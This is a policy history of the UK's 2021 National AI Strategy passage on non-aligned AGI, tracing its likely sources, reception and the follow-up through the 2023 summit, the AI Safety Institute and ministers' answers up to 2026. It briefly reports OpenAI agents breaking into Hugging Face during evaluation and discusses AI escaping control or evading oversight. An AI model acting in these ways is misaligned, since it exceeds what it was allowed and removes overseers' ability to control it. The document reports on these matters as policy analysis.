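The strategy's footnotes are the firmest evidence that page 17 drew on the work of Stuart Russell, who had argued for aligned AI since 2014. The online edition cites *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 Technology Review article by Allan Dafoe and Russell, for the phrase "non-human-aligned systems". It cites Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* for the statement that the concern is not a fringe one.

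The phrase "human-aligned direction" has a different source, a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI in national security by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The footnotes thus connect "aligned" first with Russell's work on machines that have the wrong goals and, two sentences later, with an intelligence agency's paper on AI ethics. The passage on page 60 has no footnotes.

The AI Council, an independent expert group that advised the government, had a documented influence on the strategy as a whole. Its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 made 16 recommendations, the central one being that Britain should have a national AI strategy. The government credited the council with a "central role" in gathering evidence, which included a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The University of Birmingham traced the strategy further back, to a 2017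 review on growing the British AI industry. This history explains why Britain had a strategy, but not why a plan for growing an industry mentioned non-aligned AGI.

An earlier parliamentary report took a different view. In April 2018, the House of Lords committee on AI found many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality", as quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The committee had discussed superintelligent machines but thought the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The UK Government replied that June in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). When the Lords returned to the subject, the government wrote in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the AI Council's roadmap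 echoed the committee's message.

The strategy cites the 2018 report in a footnote, and the "first focus" on existing systems matches the committee's priorities, but the "firm stance" on AGI departs from them. Prime Minister Boris Johnson's 2019 speech to the United Nations, in which he wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", probably does not explain this change. Ritchie and colleagues observe that no policy immediately followed the speech.

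*Future Proof* is the most plausible candidate for a direct influence. It appeared on 2 June 2021, less than four months before the strategy, and its lead authors wanted ministers to build extreme risks into the "upcoming AI strategy". They warned about human-level AI that is "not aligned with human objectives and values". Several of their recommendations also resemble the government's promises:

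| *Future Proof*, June 2021 | Estimated yearly cost | National AI Strategy, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve foresight and the tracking of AI progress | £600,000 | Horizon scanning, and a "more precise and timely" approach to monitoring |
| Bring technical AI experts into government | £1.5 million | Evaluate technical expertise in government |
| Provide free computing power for socially beneficial uses and for safety and alignment research | £35 million | Evaluate research infrastructure |
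| Invest further in AI safety research | Not given | A research programme whose emphasis on theory "will support safety" |
| Test AI systems for flaws throughout their lives | £200,000 | No counterpart in the section |
| Keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons | Not given | No counterpart in the section |

If officials did use the report, they weakened its recommendations. Ord and colleagues wanted the government to hire experts and supply computers, but the government promised only to evaluate whether it had enough of either.

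Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the think tank's authors, had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Penny Mordaunt, then the minister responsible for the National Resilience Strategy, said in July 2021 that the government needed to follow the work of Ord's institute on "the prospects of humanity against AI". Some people in the effective altruism movement later credited *Future Proof* with the AI strategy's section on AGI.

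This evidence does not prove that the sentence came from the report. None of the strategy's 54 footnotes cites the report, and the same ideas were available elsewhere. Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher who contributed to the report's chapter on AI, also proposed with Jack Clark in 2021 that governments monitor AI development. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a 2019 policy paper, is about the risk of a superintelligence "not controllable or aligned with human goals". Officials could also have learned the vocabulary from Russell's book. The resemblance is closest in the practical tasks, where three of the think tank's recommendations have counterparts in a single paragraph of the strategy. The report probably influenced those tasks, but no published document confirms this.

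### How readers received it

The warmest response came from Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had both been asking for such a statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh was then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In a joint statement, they found it "particularly pleasing" that the government had recognised the need for rigorous thinking about longer-term challenges. They said it must now fund its commitments in the coming Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. They counted "boosting compute capacity for academics" among those commitments, although the strategy's summary promised only a review of the country's computing needs.

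*UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy, released today* drew seven comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with their time and money. One reader was glad to see AGI safety and catastrophic risks named explicitly, and another was impressed by the "quality input the UK government has clearly received". Others discussed the PDF's layout. No commenter asked who would pay for the promised work or what "non-aligned" meant.

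Readers with other interests paid less attention to the passage on non-aligned AGI. *UK's roadmap to AI supremacy* (Kaushik, 2021), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, put the assessment of long-term safety last among seven governance tasks and did not mention AGI. The University of Birmingham found the strategy "reassuringly familiar" after the earlier reports, but that description fits the plans for skills and investment better than the AGI passage on page 60.

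Four years later, Ritchie and two colleagues concluded that the strategy's regulatory focus had remained on bias, transparency and jobs, with a section at the end proposing future work on catastrophic dangers. That describes the strategy's balance fairly. One of those colleagues, Markus Anderljung, had contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, so much of the writing about the passage comes from a small group of people who wanted it in the strategy.

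### A signal, and what it cost to send

In their foreword, ministers wrote that the strategy would "signal to the world" their intention to build the most pro-innovation regulatory environment anywhere. They were addressing investors and foreign governments as much as their own departments. The sentence on AGI can also be read as a message, telling researchers and other governments that Britain considered the subject respectable.

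The strategy's sentence on AGI is weak evidence that the government took the risk seriously, because a government that did not could have written it just as easily. Funding in the Spending Review would have been stronger evidence, since a government is less likely to spend money on a risk it does not take seriously. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh were therefore right to ask for it.

Ministers risked ridicule, however, by discussing AGI in a paper for Parliament, and the remark about science fiction shows that officials had thought of this. Publishing the sentence also allowed outsiders to hold the government to it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk soon did, noting that the government had affirmed the risk "for the first time" and urging it to build on its commitments. The Centre again asked for better tracking of AI progress and more technical experts in government, two requests from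 *Future Proof* that the strategy had only partly granted.

### Too weak, or a distraction?

The passage is open to attack from two directions, although neither criticism seems to have attracted much public support in 2021.

Someone who expected AGI within decades could say that the government had recognised a possible catastrophe and responded with only coordination and study. The section names no sum for this work, though the government could easily have afforded one. The three costed recommendations in the AI chapter of *Future Proof* came to £2.3 million a year, and the government said it had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014. The section also places no duty on companies. A laboratory in London could train a far more capable system without telling the government, and officials who had promised to monitor progress would learn of it only when it was announced.

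The government could answer that in 2021 it did not know enough to write such a duty. As in 2016, there was no agreed test for alignment, and a government short of technical staff would have struggled to interpret what companies reported. That is a good reason to begin with expertise and monitoring, and to give both a budget and a deadline, because every later step depends on them.

Only two of the strategy's ten governance actions are specifically about long-term or catastrophic risk. The others include a standard for algorithmic transparency, better methods for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy, and new guidance on ethics in the public sector. This makes it hard to argue that the strategy's attention to AGI distracts from people whom AI is already harming, for example through biased software or surveillance. Technical staff hired to study advanced systems could also help examine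 biased ones.

The objection is stronger when applied to officials' time. The Office for AI had to coordinate the work on long-term safety and also write a White Paper on regulation, due in early 2022. Because the White Paper had a deadline and companies and regulators were waiting for it, long-term safety was more likely to suffer if officials lacked time for both.

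## What the UK government did about the 2021 commitments

The Office for AI fell behind on both of the large jobs the strategy gave it. Its White Paper on regulation, due in early 2022, came out in March 2023. On long-term safety, the government had no results to report when it published its first progress report in July 2022. In 2023 it went well beyond its promises, with a £100 million taskforce, an international summit and a public institute that tests advanced AI, but most of this probably had little to do with the 2021 strategy.

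### The progress report of July 2022

The UK Government's AI Action Plan of 18 July 2022 lists what departments had done under each of the strategy's three pillars. The list is long and often very specific. For example, the Treasury had announced £117 million for centres that train doctoral students in AI, and the Rural Payments Agency was updating its map of crops in England. The plan does not mention AGI, long-term safety or catastrophic risk.

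For the governance pillar, which contains the promises on AGI, the government reported on a standard for algorithmic transparency, a roadmap for checking AI systems, a pilot of a standards hub and an £8.5 million research programme on ethics and regulation. It did not report on actions 9 and 10, but it also left out action 8, an update of the public sector's guidance on AI ethics, so officials had not singled out the long-term work. Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, found it hard to match the results in the plan with the actions in the strategy.

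The table sets the promises beside what the government had reported by the end of 2022.

| Promise of September 2021 | Reported by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Explain how defence will develop and use AI, within 3 months | Done in June 2022 |
| Use the National Security and Investment Act | In force, and listed under skills and investment |
| Evaluate research infrastructure (part of action 9) | Two reviews of computing needs |
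| Evaluate technical expertise in government (part of action 9) | Nothing |
| Set up horizon scanning, within 6 months | Nothing |
| Review emerging technologies in a National Resilience Strategy | A Resilience Framework without such a review |
| Learn how to prevent catastrophic risks (action 10) | Nothing in the Action Plan, and a related promise in the defence strategy |

The government reviewed how much computing power British researchers and companies would need. The reviews had no stated connection with safety, though their findings later mattered for it.

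The gap is stronger evidence of inaction on action 9 than on action 10. The Office for AI owned action 9, and officials would have had good reason to mention even modest work in a plan detailed enough to include a crop map. Action 10 involved defence and the security agencies, which may have done work they could not publish. No assessment of long-term safety under action 9 seems to have come out in 2021 or 2022. The government promised to update the Action Plan every year, but a second edition does not seem to have followed.

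### Existential risk in the defence strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) went further than the national strategy. It came out on 15 June, a month before the Action Plan and about six months after the date set for action 6. In it, the ministry twice promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks" as it developed its security policy. The word "existential" did not appear in the national strategy's warnings about AGI.

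The ministry did not explain which existential risks it had in mind. The examples it gave nearby include deepfakes that paralyse national decision-making, new weapons of mass destruction, and AI that escalates a conflict at machine speed. It also expected accidents, because armies in a hurry might field systems that malfunction. Yet it wrote that AI, as an enabling technology, "is not itself a threat", although the national strategy had warned that future AI might be.

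The ministry's overview uses general AI as a label on a diagram of autonomy, for the most autonomous kind of system, which makes independent decisions "within human-defined goals". This assumes that the system will have the goals people intended, which alignment researchers doubt.

The ministry also promised to keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times. *Future Proof*, the think-tank report that probably influenced the national strategy, had recommended something similar, but the strategy's AGI section omitted it. The ministry's promise is looser than the report's recommendation because it allows for AI elsewhere in the nuclear system. A prime minister could keep the sole right to order a launch and still depend on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles.

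Delivery was better organised than under the national strategy. Every part of the armed forces had six months to respond, two senior officials would oversee the work, and a board would review progress each year and revise the strategy after two years. These arrangements did not make anyone specifically responsible for existential risk. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, welcomed the promise but did not see how the ministry would recognise such risks in practice. They suggested a panel of experts in extreme risks and foresight, because the people who handle a weapon's everyday faults may not have the right skills.

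Whittlestone and her six co-authors came from the think tank behind *Future Proof* and two research centres. They had commented on drafts of the defence strategy and wrote that the promise on existential risk reflected their recommendations. No one has published a similar first-hand account of outside influence on the national strategy's sentence about AGI.

### Regulation, resilience and answers to Parliament

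The UK Government (2022) published its proposals for regulating AI on the same day as the Action Plan and took comments until 26 September. The ministerial statement in *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (UK Parliament, 2022) makes the growth of AI companies central to the approach. Existing regulators would concentrate on real risks and follow principles that would have no legal force at first (Digital Watch, *UK government issues AI action plan and outlines AI regulatory approaches*).

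In February 2023, a minister answered that the government would focus on "real risks arising from the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The answer appears in *Artificial Intelligence* on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. This focus was far from the passage on AGI. In 2021 the government had used the words "the technology itself" for one of the two dangers it wanted to protect the country from.

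Regulating how AI is used works well for a credit model, which does no harm until a bank applies it to a customer, but it does little about a system that causes harm before anyone has put it to use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being evaluated at the time, so a regulator that waited for a product would have acted too late to prevent the break-in.

In the same answer, the government did say it would "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning" for immediate and long-term risks. It had promised to establish horizon scanning by March 2022, but eleven months after that deadline it was apparently still looking for ways to do so, at least for regulation.

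Other answers from the period are blander. In June 2021, three months before the strategy, the minister Matt Warman acknowledged AI's "risks and threats" and pointed to a review of how the public sector used the technology (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport*, 2021). In November 2022, Nusrat Ghani answered a question about making AI safe for industry by promising the right rules (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). No minister seems to have answered a question about AGI between the strategy's publication and the end of 2022, possibly because nobody asked one.

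The remaining promise concerned resilience. In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), the UK government agreed with "the spirit" of a House of Lords committee's report on extreme risks. In December it published a Resilience Framework instead of the full strategy that the Cabinet Office had first planned. The framework covers floods, pandemics, cyber attacks and "rapid technological change", but does not seem to name AI as a risk. It mentions machine learning as a tool for linking data in the government's crisis centre, and emerging technologies as something to invest in.

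The framework's list of evidence includes *Future Proof*, which devotes a chapter to AI. The AI strategy resembles *Future Proof* in several places but never cites it. Whether a document cites *Future Proof* is therefore a poor measure of its influence on that document.

The framework did make one change relevant to AGI by extending the assessment period for some risks from two years to five. If human-level AI were expected in 2040, an assessment would first cover it in 2035 instead of 2038. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked for 15 to 25 years for catastrophic and existential risks in its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*. Even 15 years would have covered 2040 from 2025 onwards. The centre also wanted AI to feature more prominently, as the Cabinet Office had intended. Forecast timelines for human-level AI have since shortened faster than the government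 lengthened its horizon. Demis Hassabis's estimate of October 2026 falls within the five-year window.

When the Lords debated extreme risks on 12 January 2023, the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe named AI alongside climate change as a "chronic" risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, listed AGI among the long-term risks for which it had found planning inadequate.

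The label "chronic" affects how officials prepare for a risk. In the framework, a flood or a terrorist attack is an acute risk, for which officials plan a response to a particular event. Organised crime is chronic because it harms a country gradually over years. Some harms from AI, such as a slow rise in disinformation, are also chronic. But a system that suddenly escaped its operators' control would be an acute emergency, and officials who had planned only for a chronic problem might have no one on call to respond.

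### The White Paper, the taskforce and the summit

The Office for AI published its White Paper on 29 March 2023. It gave existing regulators five principles, such as safety and fairness, and created no new regulator or legal duty. It cited existential risk from AGI as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk that a central government team should monitor along with others. This was a modest continuation of the 2021 passage, since it assigned responsibility for monitoring the risk but did not call for alignment research.

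OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. A week before the White Paper, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The government's language changed within days. On 22 May, Viscount Camrose answered a House of Lords question about warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, by pointing to the White Paper (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the joint statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats".

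| Date in 2023 | Step | Money | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | At first, British capability and the adoption of safe models; by the summer, mainly safety research |
| 31 August | Interim report of a Commons committee | None | Advice on governing AI |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park | No joint fund | International agreement on the risks of the most advanced models |
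| 2 November | AI Safety Institute | The taskforce's £100 million to start | Test advanced models, research safety, share findings |

The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had written in April that companies were racing towards "God-like AI". In his first progress report in September, he wrote that the department had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, when the taskforce began. The government had promised under Action 9 to evaluate its technical expertise, and that figure is the closest thing to a published result of the evaluation.

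In its interim report, the Commons science and technology committee named twelve challenges for AI governance, including bias, employment and "existential" risk, and noted that experts disagreed about the last. It urged ministers to introduce an AI bill that autumn. The secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, later told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she expected no such bill in that session of Parliament.

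In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) praised the government's growing ambition but judged Britain "inadequately resilient" to the risks of AI. Part of the assessment promised under action 9 appeared in the week before the summit, 25 months after the strategy and from a different office. In a paper on future risks, the Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable systems that were misaligned or poorly controlled, though it added that many experts thought this very unlikely.

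At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They traced part of the danger to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", which is the technical sense of alignment. They did not say whose intentions would count if people disagreed.

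The new institute took over the taskforce's staff and chair. Sunak argued that companies should not be left to check the safety of their own models, a problem the 2021 strategy had left unsolved. But the institute had no legal power to demand access, so it could not test a model before release if the company refused to hand it over.

### Did the 2021 text cause any of this?

The clearest trace of the 2021 national strategy is in the 2022 defence strategy. Just before discussing existential risk, the ministry promised to "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats". The same phrase appears in the national strategy, in the paragraph after the sentence on non-aligned AGI. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly as the defence secretary called his strategy "a key element" of the national one. Either officials copied the phrase or the same person supplied it twice.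 The 2021 text therefore probably helped to produce the 2022 promise, but this was a small result because the ministry promised only to consider the risk.

The White Paper is the next most plausible result of the 2021 commitments. The Office for AI had published the 2021 strategy, and officials were preparing the White Paper long before the open letter appeared. The February 2023 answer already mentions long-term risks, and Baroness Neville-Rolfe's remark came earlier still. Both statements followed the release of ChatGPT, so they don't prove that interest in the subject had continued since 2021, but they make it more likely that a few officials had kept pursuing it.

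One commitment in the 2021 strategy also led indirectly to more computing power for safety researchers, although it had nothing to do with AGI. The strategy promised a review of the country's computing needs, and the Action Plan reported its launch. In March 2023, the review recommended more public computing power for AI research. The government then paid for new supercomputers and gave the AI Safety Institute priority access to them.

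The evidence suggests that the taskforce, the summit and the institute were responses to ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed, rather than to the 2021 commitment. In the 14 months between the strategy and ChatGPT, the government announced no money for the safety of advanced AI. It announced £100 million less than five months after ChatGPT. A taskforce motivated by the 2021 commitment would probably have begun with safety, but the government first presented it mainly as a way to build British capability. Safety became central over the next two months, as the public warnings grew louder. In a speech before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement of May 2023 to justify his concern.

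Hogarth's account also suggests that the 2021 text had little effect. He reports only one specialist in the department, which would presumably have employed more if it had spent 2022 preparing to assess long-term risk.

The possible causes are hard to separate because they came so close together. Sunak, who wanted Britain to lead in technology, became prime minister in October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT was released. But he set up the taskforce only after half a year in office, so the change of leader cannot explain the timing on its own. ChatGPT made ministers pay attention to AI, but that could equally have led to a policy focused only on growth. The government turned to catastrophic risk in the weeks when well-known researchers and company heads were publicly warning of it.

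The 2021 sentence and the 2023 policies also had some advisers in common. Jess Whittlestone contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* in 2021 and commented on the defence strategy in 2022. She and Shahar Avin, who had also worked on the defence comments, were two of the five people who wrote the August 2023 briefing with Janjeva. A small group that had pressed the same concern for years had proposals ready when ministers wanted them. On this account, the 2021 sentence was an early success for the group, and the summit would probably have taken place without that sentence.

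### AGI and loss of control in 2025 and 2026

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute and the monitoring team. According to the Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) entry for February 2024, the team maintained a register of AI risks under the previous government and looked at factors, such as model capability, that affect many risks at once. This is the kind of standing process that action 9 had called for, though it came more than two years late.

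The government's main plan for AI is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). It was written by the investor Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative in preparing the summit. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, calls the plan the fullest statement of British ambitions for AI since the 2021 strategy. The plan's chapters cover the foundations for AI, its use in public services and business, and "homegrown" AI. One of the plan's 50 recommendations was to continue supporting the safety institute.

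The UK Government's January 2026 progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* found that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. An accompanying online dashboard tracks each action separately. If the government had reported on the 2021 strategy this way, readers would have seen at once that actions 9 and 10 had no entry.

In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. People who worried in 2021 that AGI would draw attention away from biased software could say that this had happened inside one organisation, though other bodies still deal with discrimination. The institute kept AGI's central danger within its remit. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports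 that in January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan listed "the potential for loss of control presented by autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects.

In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, which the 2021 strategy had not proposed. This £15 million fund supports research on making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend and stay under human control. Its partners include Canada's safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund is small beside the government's other spending on AI. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 Lords exchange, a minister said the government had provided £500 million, about 33 times as much, to its Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British companies.

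Ministers now give a standard reply to questions about AGI. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether the government had assessed the effect of superintelligent AI on national security. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd replied in November that there was considerable debate about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". She also pointed to the institute. Parallel Parliament shows that she gave much the same reply that December. Narayan repeated it for AGI in January.

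In 2021, the government took seriously the risk of *non-aligned* AGI. In similar language, it now takes seriously the possibility that somebody will build AGI at all, and it usually describes the danger as loss of control. That description is easier to defend, because officials can test whether a system evades oversight without settling what its goals are. However, it does not cover a system that stays under its owner's control and serves only its owner.

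The head of MI5 has also warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", words a peer quoted in a Lords debate that January (Westminster Brief). In March, Narayan said the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress" in AI (Parallel Parliament).

In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department kept its own register. He said the government kept all its scenarios under review but did not promise to add one about losing control of AI. The government was still calling AI a chronic risk three years after Baroness Neville-Rolfe used the label.

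The law has changed even less. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In April 2026 Narayan still said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. The following month, according to Westminster Brief's record of the session, he described the government's approach as expertise in the institute, a private industry that checks AI systems, and regulation at the point of use. An MP then told him that voluntary commitments through the institute were not enough for a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons. Under the government's approach, the institute can examine a dangerous model before its release only if the developer agrees.
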